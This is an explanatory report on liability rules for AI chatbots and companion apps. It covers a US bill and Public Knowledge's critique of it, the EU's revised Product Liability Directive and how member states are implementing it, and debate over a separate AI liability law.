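*Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, by the US technology-policy group Public Knowledge, warns that the bill could make small developers stop releasing open-source models because they can't control how others use them. The concern is reasonable, since even a successful defence costs money. But Public Knowledge overstates the danger when it suggests that developers would be liable for unforeseeable uses. The bill's strict liability covers only reasonably foreseeable use and misuse, and excludes harm caused solely by someone else's substantial changes. The bill also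 requires the claimant to prove that a better design existed, but Public Knowledge describes developers as having to disprove it.

The bill is still in the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, a page on a bill-tracking site. Another tracking site, PolicyRisk, lists senators Peter Welch and Angus King among the supporters who joined in March 2026. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it by then.

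### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and AI and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even without proof that they were careless. EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to write it into national law. It applies to products that companies place on the market after December 8 that year.

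Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that claimants can seek compensation for medically recognised psychological injury. This could matter to a companion-app user who develops a serious mental illness but has no physical injury. The user would still have to prove a defect, damage and a link between them. If technical complexity makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it, and the company can then try to disprove it.

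Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence in an understandable form. In the example, a family might obtain test results showing that the app passed the published scripts but failed in new conversations. A company could respond by running fewer tests, so disclosure works better when an outside auditor does the testing. Reed Smith advises companies to review how long they keep documents and to protect confidential legal analysis. This is ordinary legal advice, but companies might try to use both practices to limit what claimants can find.

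Most countries let a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, though Finland doesn't allow this defence at all. Companion-app companies would find it hard to use in suicide cases, since researchers can now cheaply test the apps in long crisis conversations.

Manufacturers can also be liable for faulty updates, or for failing to provide security updates while they control the software (Januschewsky 2026, in *Neue Produkthaftung*). Liability for updates matters for chatbots because a company can change the model behind an app overnight. A one-time test before launch would not protect users from such a change.

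Some countries have not yet passed laws to implement the directive. By Reed Smith's count in the summer of 2026, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, and twelve countries had drafts. Germany, one of the twelve, passed its law on October 8. Austria consulted on a draft until November 12, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4, according to Januschewsky. A family generally can't use a directive against a private company until national law implements it, so the family's rights may depend for a while on where they live.

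In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to bring fault-based claims over harm from AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026. A centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on simplifying the AI Act replied that the Act already gave Europe a full set of rules. One Green member wants any new law to cover harm during development and testing, before a product is on the market.
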